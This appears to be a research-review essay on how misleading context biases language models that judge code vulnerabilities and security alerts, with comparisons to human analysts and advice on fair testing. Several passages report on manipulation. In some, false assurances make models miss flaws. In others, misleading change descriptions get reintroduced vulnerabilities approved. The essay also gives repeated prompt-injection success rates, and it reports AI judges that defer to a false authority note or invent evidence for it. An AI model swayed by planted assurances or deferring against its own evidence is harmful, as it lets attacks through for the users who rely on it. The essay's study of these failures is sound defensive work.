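In 2026, several research groups ran biasing experiments on language models, mostly by asking them whether code had a security flaw. Code is convenient because public datasets pair real vulnerable functions with the developers' later fixes. Researchers can show a model both versions with any context they choose, then count the misses and false alarms.

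Most of these models gave a single judgment on evidence that the researchers had chosen, much like an examiner who receives two prints. But a language-model investigator in a real incident has to search for evidence.

### Author names, stakes and earlier verdicts

Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, gave eight models 435 vulnerable C and C++ functions and the 435 patched versions. The paper first appeared in June. The code stayed the same while the researchers changed one sentence of the prompt:

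| What varied | Reassuring version | Alarming version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Author | A principal security engineer wrote the code | A newly hired junior developer wrote it |
| Stakes | Recognizing safe code prevents delays from false alarms | Missing vulnerable code can lead to a breach |
| Earlier verdict | An automated analysis marked the code safe | An automated analysis marked it vulnerable |

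The next table shows how much more often, in percentage points, each model flagged code after the alarming version than after the reassuring one. The number before the slash is for vulnerable functions, where flagging more often means fewer misses, and the number after it is for patched functions, where it means more false alarms.

| Model | Author | Stakes | Earlier verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
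| Llama 4 Maverick | +13 / +13 | +36 / +31 | +9 / +9 |
| Llama 3.3 | +18 / +18 | +35 / +37 | +41 / +45 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +17 / +16 | +20 / +23 | +25 / +20 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | +22 / +23 | +26 / +30 | +28 / +24 |
| Mistral Small 3 | +24 / +25 | +30 / +27 | −9 / −14 |
| GPT-5.2 | −4 / −6 | +21 / +22 | −9 / −11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1 / −2 | +14 / +19 | +28 / +32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +4 / +3 | +20 / +21 | +4 / +5 |

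The two numbers in each cell are nearly equal. Across all the C and C++ results, including a second wording of each cue, every extra point of detection came with 0.99 extra points of false alarms. Shahriar and colleagues conclude that the cues make a model more or less likely to call code vulnerable but barely change how well it tells vulnerable code from safe code. Thompson's model of fingerprint examiners predicts the same kind of threshold shift.

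The models could barely tell vulnerable functions from patched ones, however. Half of the functions were vulnerable, and between 49% and 55% of those a model flagged were vulnerable. Even at the top of that range, a model was only about 1.2 times as likely to flag a vulnerable function as a patched one. Someone guessing at random who starts to say "vulnerable" more often will also flag more functions of both kinds, by the same amount. The experiment shows that the cues moved the models' threshold for flagging a function, but it can't show whether they would make a model that was good at the task worse at telling the two kinds apart.

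The cues affected detection less for flaws that a model could recognize from a familiar pattern than for flaws that required it to follow values through the code. The author's name changed detection by about 9 points for the first kind and 17 for the second. Fingerprint examiners' decisions are also least stable on difficult pairs.

Claude Sonnet 4.6's verdicts on 27 vulnerable functions differed depending on who was named as the author. It caught 12 flaws only when the code was attributed to the junior developer and 15 only when it was attributed to the security engineer, so the totals differed by only three. Shahriar and colleagues interpret this as two opposite effects that cancel out. It could also be noise, because a model's answers can vary between runs of the same prompt. As with the fingerprint experiments, we would need to know how many verdicts change when the story stays the same.

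### Whether the models should have ignored the cues

Some of the shift may be reasonable. The sentence about avoiding false alarms reduced detection by an average of 25 points compared with a neutral prompt, while the warning about a breach made almost no difference. An analyst whose employer stresses avoiding false alarms should escalate fewer alerts, so a model that flags less code when given that sentence may just be following instructions.

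If a tool is any good, its earlier verdict is also evidence about whether the code is vulnerable. Someone who starts out thinking that a flaw is likely needs less evidence to report one, so she will raise more false alarms even if she looks carefully. Shahriar and colleagues therefore aren't quite right when they reply that a model using such information sensibly would look harder at the code, which shouldn't produce more false alarms. The problem is that a developer who reads both the tool's verdict and the model's may count the tool's evidence twice, as jurors may do with a confession.

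The models' explanations are better evidence that something went wrong. GPT-5.2 called nine vulnerable functions safe under a neutral prompt but vulnerable when the prompt described the author as a security engineer. It identified the real flaw in two of the nine, was partly right in two more, and gave a wrong reason in five. Nine cases are too few for a reliable rate, but they show that a model can reach the correct verdict for a wrong stated reason.

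### Files described as safe

Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agrees Too Much*, tested six models on whole files instead of single functions. The models judged 247 vulnerable files and 250 patched ones under five prompts, which ranged from asserting that the file had a specific type of flaw to asserting that it didn't. The paper first appeared in March, and the figures here come from its latest version.

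Prompts that suggested a flaw had little effect on most models, because those models already flagged nearly every file. The prompt that strongly asserted the file was safe had a large effect. The table shows the share of files each model flagged and the discrimination (d′) calculated from those shares.

| Model | Neutral: vulnerable / patched | Neutral d′ | "Safe": vulnerable / patched | "Safe" d′ |
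| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 97% / 97% | 0.1 | 4% / 2% | 0.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96% / 93% | 0.2 | 79% / 66% | 0.4 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97% / 95% | 0.2 | 54% / 49% | 0.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68% / 68% | 0.0 | 9% / 5% | 0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% / 96% | 0.2 | 76% / 55% | 0.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96% / 88% | 0.5 | 89% / 71% | 0.7 |

GPT-4o-mini went from detecting 240 of the 247 vulnerable files to nine. Claude Opus 4.5 lost only 7 points, which was not statistically significant.

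Discrimination (d′) did not fall in five of the six models and may have improved, but d′ values near the extremes are imprecise, so small differences between them mean little. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right about 51% of the files under the neutral prompt and 60% after the assertion, because it flagged fewer patched files. The share of its correct detections that named the actual flaw also rose, from 42% to 59%. A false assurance can thus raise the average accuracy of a model that flags too many files, while also causing it to miss many more real flaws.

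The false-alarm rates are also upper limits. Alexopoulos and colleagues checked 240 flags on patched files and found that a quarter pointed to genuine flaws unrelated to the one the developers had fixed. For Claude Opus 4.5, the share was more than half. The newest models may therefore discriminate better than their rates in the table would indicate.

In a separate test of automated code review, misleading descriptions got reviewers to approve changes that reintroduced 32 of 33 known vulnerabilities.

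### False assurances and false alarms

In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) used claims that the code itself could refute, unlike a note that a function is "safe", which gives a model nothing specific to check. Their October study covers 916 pairs of vulnerable and patched functions and 11 model configurations.

The researchers wrote a program that analyses C and C++ code and produces notes about risky operations, such as reading from an array. For some vulnerable functions, they replaced a true note with a false assurance that the code contained the missing safety check. For some patched functions, they used a false warning that an existing check was missing or did not protect the operation. They compared each false note with true notes about the same operations, so simply having a note could not explain the difference.

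| Model | Misses: true notes → false assurance | False alarms: true notes → false alarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-chat | 25% → 36% | 33% → 21% |
| DeepSeek-flash, with reasoning | 13% → 10% | 63% → 45% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro, with reasoning | 3% → 17% | 71% → 68% |
| Qwen-plus | 12% → 13% | 69% → 61% |

The false assurance made DeepSeek-chat miss more flaws, while the false alarm made it report fewer nonexistent flaws, apparently because it examined the operation in question and found the check. Its answers disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances.

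Liu and Gao then registered a prediction and tested it on seven more models. They measured how far each false note moved verdicts towards its own claim:

asymmetry = shift towards "safe" after a false assurance − shift towards "vulnerable" after a false alarm

The asymmetry would be zero if models were equally ready to follow a note in either direction. It averaged 0.16 in the new models (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24). False assurances significantly increased misses in four of these seven models, by 13 to 19 points. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy in any of the 11 configurations.

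This qualifies the volume-knob account. Liu and Gao argue that a claim that a check is missing prompts a model to look for it, while a claim that the check is present gives the model a reason not to look. When they asked DeepSeek-chat to verify such assurances, it refuted 76% of the false ones and only 2% of the true ones.

The results for alarms are less favorable. DeepSeek-chat refuted 79% of the false alarms but also 45% of the true concerns. Some of its apparent skill at catching false alarms may therefore be a general tendency to dismiss alarms, which would be dangerous in alert triage.

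A false assurance may also be harder to refute, because the model has to show that something is absent. When DeepSeek-chat checked every note on a function separately, it refuted all the false claims for 48 of 57 patched functions but only 36 of 57 vulnerable ones. Inattention probably explains much, but not all, of the asymmetry.

### Experiments that found little effect

In *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, Thornton (2026) tested eight models on 100 vulnerable code samples in Python, JavaScript and Java. The study compared code without comments to the same code with comments meant to hide the flaw, some of which falsely claimed that a security team had approved the code. With the misleading comments, detection rates changed by −5 to +4 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. The five commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and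 GPT-5.2, caught 89% to 96% of the flaws when the code had no comments.

This is good evidence that not every reassuring remark will fool a frontier model, but the test was fairly easy. Thornton wrote the samples himself and confirmed that conventional analysis tools could detect every flaw. These are probably the recognizable kinds of flaw, whose detection was least affected by cues in Shahriar and colleagues' study. The sample was also small. If a tenth of a model's verdicts changed between conditions, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would extend about six percentage points in each direction.

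Every sample was vulnerable, so the experiment can't measure false alarms.

Two studies that don't involve code also suggest that models aren't influenced by everything they read. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) tested models that judge whether requests and responses are safe, and found that completely irrelevant information barely changed most judges' scores. But those scores combine misses and false alarms, so opposite changes in the two could partly cancel out.

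*Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) compared how much relevant remarks and irrelevant ones of the same grammatical form shifted models' choices between people in a triage dilemma. Relevant remarks generally shifted choices more than twice as much, although irrelevant ones could still have a significant effect. Llama 3.3 70B without reasoning was the exception, with no clear gap between the two.

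### Suspects and defendants

Lee, Kang and Shin (2026), in *Can We Entrust Justice to AI?*, studied a task closer to a detective's. They added details about gender, race or personal relationships to murder mysteries and looked for changes in the models' reasoning and conclusions. The details influenced every model. The models' explanations often described a detail as irrelevant even though it had affected the conclusion, so an explanation is a poor guide to what influenced a conclusion. In some cases, the reasoning changed but the conclusion stayed correct.

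Hostile relationships had significantly more influence than race or gender. Lee and colleagues treat the influence of hostility as bias. That influence is harder to condemn than the influence of race, because hatred can be a motive and a detective should care whether a suspect hated the victim. Using the relationship as evidence would be an error only if the rest of the case made it irrelevant or if the model gave it too much weight.

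*Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison with people. In an earlier experiment, 120 Polish judges, prosecutors, defense attorneys and laypeople read six simplified criminal cases and rated the defendant's guilt from 1 to 10. Bessis and colleagues gave English translations of the same cases to GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, with 720 runs per model for the main comparison. They varied whether the incriminating or the exonerating evidence came last, and whether the model also gave a rating halfway through.

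The table shows how much higher the average final guilt rating was when the incriminating evidence came last:

| | One rating at the end | Ratings halfway and at the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 0.84 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4o | 1.23 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.23 | 0.60 |

The order of the evidence affected GPT-4o about as much as it affected people, and GPT-5.2 much less. In people, giving a rating halfway through strengthened the influence of the later evidence, lowering the final rating by 0.54 when that evidence was exonerating and raising it by 0.39 when it was incriminating. But in GPT-4o, it raised the final rating in both cases, by 0.70 and 1.27 respectively. An experimenter who looked only at the order effect could easily have concluded that GPT-4o judged cases as people do.

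The order effect is also the opposite of what confirmation bias would produce. Someone who clung to her first impression would rate guilt higher when the incriminating evidence came first.

### Newer models and models that search

The experiments on author names, files described as safe, code comments and court cases all used models released before mid-2026. None of the OpenAI models in those experiments was newer than GPT-5.2. The murder-mystery paper appeared at a conference in July, so its models must be older too.

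False assurances can still mislead newer models. Liu and Gao tested versions of Qwen3.7 dated June and July 2026. After false assurances, the share of flaws missed rose by 13 percentage points for the June version and 14 for the July version. These results don't cover the latest models from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI.

*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (November 2026) tested ten models as they searched for an answer. The researchers changed which document came first on an otherwise identical page of results. The order had a detectable effect in nine of the models, ranging from 7.6 to 66 percentage points. For the tenth, Anthropic's Fable, too many responses were missing to tell even the direction of the effect.

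When the models instead received all the documents in full at the start, the order had no detectable effect in nine of the ten. The two tasks differed in more than timing, so this doesn't prove that searching caused the difference. But the pattern resembles the results from intelligence analysts, who showed more bias in experiments where they formed a view before seeing all the evidence. Tests that give a model the complete file at the start may therefore underestimate how easily a language-model investigator gets stuck on an early lead.

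Misleading context can sway a language model even when it has tools to check the evidence. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested four models that used tools to judge whether other AI agents had completed their tasks. A false note from a supposed authority overturned up to 40% of the models' correct verdicts, even when they had collected decisive evidence. That was the highest figure across the four models and five datasets, so the typical effect was smaller.

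### Remedies

Telling a model to be careful is about as unreliable as telling fingerprint experts to ignore a story they've been given. Bessis and colleagues found that telling GPT-4o to take its time and reason thoroughly reduced the order effect by 0.32 points on the ten-point scale but didn't remove it. Telling it to act as a legal expert made no reliable difference.

Shahriar and colleagues tested whether explicit warnings protect models from misleading information about a code change. Without a warning, the misleading information made Gemini 2.5 Pro miss 45% of the flaws it had previously detected, and GPT-5.2 miss 33%. With a warning, these rates fell to 6% and 9%. But the five open-weight models still missed at least 39% after the same warning, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 16% to 25%.

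Instructions that seem to work can also fail on new data. Liu and Gao rewrote the assurances as claims that the model should verify, which raised DeepSeek-chat's detection of flaws under false assurances from 64% to 82%. On new pairs of functions, detection rose only from 38% to 45%, which could have been due to chance. They had picked the best of four strategies using the same data that produced the first gain, which tends to exaggerate the benefit.

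Making verification a separate step worked better. One call to the model checked each note against the code, and another judged the code after seeing which notes had failed. This doubled the number of model calls. In a test on 300 new pairs, it raised DeepSeek-chat's detection rate under false assurances from 54% to 66% without reducing the rate under true notes. For Qwen-plus, the 6-point gain was not statistically significant.

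Liu and Gao also tried something like sequential unmasking, in which the model judged the code without notes, then received them and reconsidered. This made true notes slightly more useful but gave little protection against false assurances. The early judgment helps only if the model still gives it enough weight after reading the notes.

The most direct remedy is to remove the misleading text, as laboratories do when they blind examiners. In the automated reviews by Alexopoulos and colleagues, 32 cases passed review with misleading text. Deleting the description of the change restored detection in 16 of them, and also deleting the commit message (the developer's short note on the change) and code comments restored it in 12 more. The remaining four had also passed review without any misleading text.

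However, Thornton found that deleting code comments reduced detection in weaker models, because some comments helped them understand the code. Detection rose to 97% when he instead gave models the findings of a conventional analysis tool to verify. He tested no safe code, so we don't know how many false alarms this would add. The experiments with false assurances show that this method also needs a safeguard against the tool's mistakes.

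Developers could also train models to resist irrelevant cues. *Making Bias Non-Predictive* (2026) does this with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. In one example, a model answered a question about expert witnesses correctly until the researchers added that somebody practiced karate. The trained version still answered correctly with that detail included.

### What "confirmation bias" means in a model

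Researchers testing a model usually observe only its outputs, so they have to define confirmation bias as a pattern in those outputs. *DERELAB* (2026), a benchmark in which evidence arrives over several turns, uses this measure:

BiasGap = accuracy on updates that fit the model's current belief − accuracy on updates that contradict it

A significant positive gap between accuracy on fitting updates and accuracy on contradicting ones counts as confirmation bias. If fitting updates call for the same answer and contradicting ones call for a new answer, a program that ignores all updates and always repeats its previous answer would have the largest possible gap. It would score 100% on the first kind and 0% on the second, although it has no beliefs and weighs no evidence.

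The term "confirmation bias" also covers quite different failures. Brown and colleagues sorted the changes in their judges' behavior into three types. Some judges stopped investigating at the first sign that the false note was right, much like the one-sided search that Nickerson describes in people. Others invented evidence for the note. Still others checked the evidence and reached the correct conclusion but deferred to the note anyway, which looks more like obedience than confirmation bias.

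Such patterns could have several causes. Models learn from text written by people, so they may reproduce people's habits of judgment. Developers also train them to be agreeable, which could make them too ready to accept what a prompt asserts. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) identified attention heads (components that carry information from one part of a text to another) that may be involved. When these heads attended to irrelevant context, direct support for the correct answer fell. This mechanism could cause distraction without any belief or wish to defend one.

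A model's training data may also include the classic experiments. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested Jev, a model designed for quick, cheap decisions. Jev answered a well-known reasoning puzzle perfectly but got an edited version wrong every time. Results on famous tests of human bias may therefore partly reflect memorization. In another test, an irrelevant dice value changed Jev's estimate of a criminal sentence, an anchoring effect also seen in people, but some of Jev's other results went in the opposite direction from people's.

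Small changes in wording can reverse an effect. Mistral Small 3's detection rate for flaws was 9 percentage points lower when the prompt said an analysis had marked the code "vulnerable" than when it said "safe". When the prompt instead said that the code "did not pass" or "passed" its security checks, the rate was 22 points higher with "did not pass". A person who distrusted automated tools might react against both statements, but it is hard to think of a reason why someone would react against one and follow the other.

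The cause of a human error can't be inferred from the error alone either, and researchers still disagree about whether context changes what examiners see or only what they decide. But some explanations of human bias are unlikely to apply to models. Heuer thought analysts defend their written judgments partly because they have a stake in them, while most of the models in these experiments started each case with no memory of the previous one.

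"Contextual bias" is a safer term than "confirmation bias" for most of these results, because the researchers varied the context and rarely established what the model believed beforehand. *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026) found that irrelevant context often did more than strengthen or weaken a fixed bias, so even a careful measurement of the bias in one setting, or a correction that works there, may not hold in another.

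## How to compare human and model failure rates

In April 2026, Begimher and colleagues reported that their agent detected 97.1% of the real attacks in SIR-Bench, their test of incident-response agents, and rejected 73.4% of the false alarms. They put experienced (tier 2) analysts at 85–90% and 70–80%. Taking the middle of each human range gives these values for discrimination (d′) and the decision threshold (c):

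| | Attacks detected | False alarms rejected | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent | 97.1% | 73.4% | 2.5 | −0.6 |
| Analysts | 87.5% | 75% | 1.8 | −0.2 |

On these figures, the agent is considerably better than people at telling attacks from false alarms, and it also has a lower threshold for reporting an attack. Even analysts at the top of both ranges would reach a d′ of only 2.1.

The comparison with human analysts is inconclusive because no analysts worked through the same 794 SIR-Bench cases as the agent. Begimher and colleagues attribute the human figures to "SOC operational data" without saying how many analysts or alerts the data cover. Operational records also leave out any attack that nobody noticed. The analysts may have had harder alerts, fewer tools or less time than the agent. The mix of cases was probably different too, since about 60% of the SIR-Bench cases are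 real attacks, while only 0.01% of the alerts at the US supercomputing center were related to successful ones.

Security engineers labeled the SIR-Bench cases and agreed with each other on 94.2% of the triage decisions. That figure measures how consistently they wrote the answer key, and is weak evidence of how accurate analysts would be under time pressure.

The agent's figure is also uncertain, because the results for each type of attack imply that it rejected about 219 of the 319 false alarms, or 68.7%. That would put it below the human range rather than inside it, although d′ would still be about 2.4.

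Begimher and colleagues also combine the two rates into one score, which is meant to give detection nine times the weight of rejecting false alarms. The agent scores 0.94 and the analysts 0.86. These scores match the intended formula, but the formula printed in the paper swaps the two rates. Applied as printed, it puts the analysts slightly ahead, at 0.76 to 0.75, which shows how much a combined score depends on its weights.

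### Assumed analysts and measured ones

Other human figures are hypothetical. Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense*, model a company where an AI system flags possible attacks and analysts review some or all of its alerts. They assume that analysts confirm 90% of real attacks and 5% of false alarms, and call their operating points "illustrative". In the model, when analysts review all of the alerts instead of 12%, the system's detection rate falls from 97.1% to 88.5% and its false-alarm rate falls from 12.6% to 0.7%.

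The fall in detection follows from how Aljumaily and colleagues built the model. An attack that the AI system flags and nobody reviews counts as caught, so reviewers can only remove detections, and any imperfect reviewer does. The size of the fall depends on the assumed 90%. Chowdhury and Tanvir similarly simulate analysts who escalate an alert only if a detector gives it at least a 70% chance of being an attack, a threshold they did not measure.

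*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested 167 professional security analysts on emails that Microsoft employees had reported as possible phishing. Each analyst judged 25 emails, and 52 of the analysts worked without help from AI.

| Source | Attacks recognized | False alarms dismissed | d′ | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Begimher and colleagues | 85–90% | 70–80% | 1.8 | Unspecified operational data |
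| Aljumaily and colleagues | 90% | 95% | 2.9 | Assumption |
| Bono | 82% | 65% | 1.3 | 52 analysts judging emails |

If the hypothetical company's analysts had the measured rates, full review would give a detection rate of 81% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, about seven times the published 0.7%. Emails differ from network alerts, so the measured rates may not be more realistic for that company, but the conclusion depends on which analyst rates are assumed.

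The Microsoft trial also comes close to a matched comparison, because Microsoft's agent judged the same 93 emails as the analysts. It got all of them right, but only 11 were malicious. On larger samples, according to Bono, the agent catches about 80% of malicious emails, and about 80% of the emails it flags are malicious. If about 12% of emails are malicious, as in the trial, this implies a false-alarm rate of about 3% and a d′ of about 2.8, twice that of the unaided analysts. However, the analysts had to work from screenshots and text files, and their pay depended partly on speed. Expert graders with more time supplied the correct answers, so people can evidently do much better than 82% and 65%.

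### Designing a fair test

Published guidance covers much of what these comparisons leave out. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, and say that much of it also applies to cybersecurity. They want developers to report the number of human participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, their performance and its uncertainty, and how their test differed from the model's. Developers should also report the time, tools and incentives participants had, because a rushed or unmotivated group produces an artificially low baseline.

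*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving people and models the same instructions, response format and tools. It also proposes testing a representative sample of adults, which suits a measure of general ability. For language-model investigators, McCaslin and colleagues' advice to compare models with experts makes more sense.

Benchmark authors often omit the human baseline or the time limit people were given. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 reports on tests of models that interpret images. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit.

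A fair test of human and model investigators could work like this:

1. Researchers collect real attacks and false alarms with known answers, ideally by running the attacks themselves on a test network.
2. They make several versions of each case. The neutral version has no comment. In the others, a colleague's note says that the activity is harmless, or that it is an attack. Both notes appear with real attacks and with false alarms, because participants could otherwise learn to do the opposite of whatever a note says.
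3. To test deception, they add a version with false log entries.
4. People and models get the same logs, search tools, instructions and time limit.
5. They choose from the same answers: "attack", "harmless" and "inconclusive". The instructions explain what would happen after each.
6. The researchers assign versions at random, and nobody judges two versions of the same case within a short time.
7. They repeat some judgments on unchanged cases, by running the model again and by giving people the case again months later. This measures ordinary inconsistency.
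8. They report hits and false alarms for each version, then d′ and the threshold, and list inconclusive answers separately.

An experiment in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* illustrates why the tools matter. Four models each judged the same attack on a web server 100 times. They never recognized it when they had only a vague alert and a summary of the logs, but they recognized it in 81% to 100% of runs when they could search the logs through a fixed workflow. Because every run concerned the same attack, these rates measure how consistently the models recognized that attack, and the rates for other attacks could be quite different.

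Failure rates depend just as much on the answer options. With the workflow, GPT-5-mini recognized the attack every time, but answered "uncertain" in all 100 runs on harmless activity. Its accuracy is 50% if we count those answers as errors and 100% if we leave them out. Fingerprint examiners' accuracy also depends on how we count their inconclusive answers. If a human has to review every "uncertain" case, the model saved nobody any work. An analyst who had to choose between "attack" and "harmless" couldn't have produced this result.

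A model's failure rate also depends on how developers organize its work. Tsegai and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the same 1,247 alerts and the same search tools under five common designs, such as reaching a verdict in one pass or reviewing its own answer. These designs missed 40% to 70% of the attack-related alerts. A sixth design, in which one agent challenges the proposed verdict and another makes the final decision, missed 3%. The researchers created it after studying failures on these same alerts, so it may do worse on others. Even so, the choice of design could determine the result of a comparison with people.

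Finally, the test needs enough attacks. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 judged 97.1% of one set of alerts correctly, but the set had only five real attacks, and GPT-5 missed one of them. For the test to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 10% miss rate from a 15% miss rate, each group would have to judge about 680 attacks, and more if the same people judged many of them.

### An invented example

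Here are invented results for a test with 100 real attacks and 100 false alarms in each row. The note is a colleague's remark that the alert is probably harmless, which is misleading when the alert is for a real attack.

| | Attacks missed | False alarms escalated | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People, no note | 15 | 20 | 1.9 | −0.1 |
| Model, no note | 6 | 12 | 2.7 | −0.2 |
| People, with the note | 22 | 15 | 1.8 | +0.1 |
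| Model, with the note | 35 | 2 | 2.4 | +0.8 |

On neutral cases, the model makes about half as many errors as people (18 against 35). With the note, people and the model make 37 errors each, but the model misses 35 attacks and people miss 22. The model is still better at telling attacks from harmless cases. The note mainly moved its threshold for calling something an attack, as context did in the experiments on code.

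Whether the model or people miss fewer attacks overall depends on how often attacks come with a false reassurance. If s is the share that do, the model misses 6 + 29s attacks in every 100 and people miss 15 + 7s, so the model does better when s is below about 41%. False reassurances may well be rarer than that in ordinary work. But an attacker who discovers the weakness can try to put one into every attack, and then a company can no longer estimate s from past cases.

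### Equal averages, unequal risks

Suppose 100 companies each have one analyst who misses 5% of attacks, and the analysts' mistakes are independent. A new attack will get past about five of them. If the companies all use the same model, and it also misses 5% of attacks, one attack in 20 may succeed at every company and the rest at none. The average attack has five victims in both cases, but an attack that hits all 100 companies is likely only when they share a model.

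Shared errors also limit the value of a second reviewer. If misleading evidence fools each reviewer with probability p, and their errors have correlation ρ, the probability that it fools both is

p² + ρ·p(1 − p)

If two reviewers each fail 20% of the time and their failures are independent, both fail 4% of the time. If their failures have a correlation of 0.5, both fail 12% of the time, and the second reviewer catches 40% of what the first misses instead of 80%. For wrong exclusions by fingerprint examiners in 2011, the published estimates imply a correlation of only about 0.1, and no two examiners made the same false identification.

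Language models seem to have more in common. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. More accurate models had more similar errors, even if they came from different companies. We can't use the 60% as ρ, because it measures how often two wrong models chose the same answer, while ρ in the formula depends on how often both models are wrong.

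Having models vote may not help much. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. If 15 models were each right only 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and their errors were independent, their majority vote would be right about 95% of the time.

Tsegai and colleagues measured shared errors in alert triage itself. All five common designs missed the same 26 of the 225 attack-related alerts and caught the same 32. If their errors had been independent, they would have had about nine misses and four catches in common. But each of the other 199 alerts was caught by at least one design, so reorganizing the investigation produced some useful variety even with a single model.

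Running the same design three times and taking a majority vote did not reduce misses. The vote missed 54% of the attack-related alerts, while a single run missed about half. If a model is wrong about half the time, a majority vote wouldn't help even if the runs were independent.

### Adversaries who try again

An adversary can also keep trying. If each attempt has a 5% chance of fooling the investigator and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is

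1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

An analyst may become suspicious after the third strange email, but a model that starts each case with no memory of earlier ones won't. An attacker may also be able to practice in private on the same model, which is hard to do with a company's analysts.

But a failed attempt can get the attacker locked out for good. If each failure has a 10% chance of doing so, his chance of success within 20 attempts falls to about 33%.

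Real attempts aren't independent either. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test of hidden instructions aimed at an older Anthropic model. The attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one strong attack, 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, ten would have succeeded 38% of the time and 100 would have succeeded 99% of the time. The model apparently resisted some kinds of attack however often the attacker tried. Reporting only the 4.7% makes the model look much safer than it is against a persistent attacker, but extrapolating from that figure as if attempts were independent can exaggerate the danger.

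### Consistency

Two models with similar average scores can differ in how bad their worst answers are. In August 2026, Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, published a test of 66 combinations of models and reasoning settings. The models searched 80,054 synthetic log records and rated their confidence that the logs were synthetic from 0 to 100. In each of five rounds, each combination did this in four roles, such as threat hunter, and Talos averaged the four scores.

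| GPT-5.6 Sol setting | Median score | Lowest round | Highest round | Cost per round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medium | 81.5 | 80.25 | 88.75 | $15 |
| High | 87.25 | 70.25 | 89.5 | $29 |
| Extra high | 92.75 | 92 | 95.75 | $39 |
| Ultra | 96.25 | 95 | 98 | $55 |

The high setting had a better median than the medium one, but its worst round was ten points lower. A company that worries most about occasional bad answers might prefer the medium setting, which also costs half as much. But five rounds are too few to rule out rare failures, since a failure that happens once in 20 rounds has a 77% chance of not appearing in five.

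Claude Sonnet 4.6 returned output in the wrong format in 15 of 29 attempts at its maximum setting, and safeguards blocked 21 of 31 attempts with Anthropic's Fable. A comparison that leaves out attempts with no usable answer understates the model's failure rate, because in practice nobody would have judged those alerts.

With the same setting and logs, a model typically scored five points higher as a threat hunter than as a detection engineer. All the logs were synthetic, so the test provides no false-alarm rate, and we can't tell whether the threat hunter role made models better at recognizing synthetic logs or just more likely to call any logs synthetic. The test also included no human reviewers.

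### Choosing the human comparator

A model can do worse than an analyst working alone and still improve that analyst's work. In Kramer and colleagues' study of incident summaries at Google, security analysts preferred summaries written by people alone to those written by a model alone, by 128 to 83. The model's summaries omitted important details in 35% of the comparisons and contained factual errors in 42%. But when people edited the model's drafts, analysts preferred the edited summaries to those written by people alone, by 116 to 17.

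The second comparison is less certain because it relies on only two analysts. The human summaries also came from ordinary work in 2022 and 2023, while the assisted ones were written by study participants, who may have taken more care. The model was Gemini 1.5 Flash from 2024, so newer models could do better on their own.

Assistance can do harm when the model is wrong. In the Microsoft trial, Bono showed 56 analysts the agent's verdict and reasons for each email, and falsified some of the verdicts. The table covers emails that the agent had supposedly judged harmless:

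| | Malicious emails recognized | Harmless emails flagged | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Analysts without the verdict | 83% | 35% | 1.3 | −0.3 |
| Analysts shown the verdict | 54% | 14% | 1.2 | +0.5 |

Analysts who saw a false "harmless" verdict missed 46% of the malicious emails, while unaided analysts missed 17%. The verdict barely changed their ability to tell malicious emails from harmless ones, but it made them much more reluctant to report an attack.

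Part of this shift was sensible. The assisted analysts knew that about 95% of the agent's "harmless" verdicts were correct, so they had good reason to want stronger evidence before disagreeing. They also saw the emails in a different order from the unaided group, which may explain some of the difference.

Bono concludes that analysts should not spend time on emails the agent has cleared, because they usually agree with the agent. But analysts in the trial caught 54% of the attacks it had supposedly missed. One in 20 of the cleared emails was malicious. Reviewing 20 of them would therefore catch an extra attack about half the time, but would also raise two or three false alarms. Whether that is worth an analyst's time depends on how much damage a missed attack would do.

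A team whose analysts review each other's decisions has different failure rates from a lone analyst. If two analysts each independently miss 20% of attacks, and either can escalate an alert, the team misses only 4%. But if each also independently escalates 10% of false alarms, the team escalates 19% of them. A company whose analysts check each other's dismissals should compare a model with the whole team on both rates. If nobody currently checks dismissals, the company should compare the model with a lone analyst.

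### Better than the average analyst

One possible standard for deployment is that a model outperforms the average analyst. If it produces fewer false positives and fewer false negatives on the alerts that analysts handle, waiting for a more accurate model means missing more attacks.

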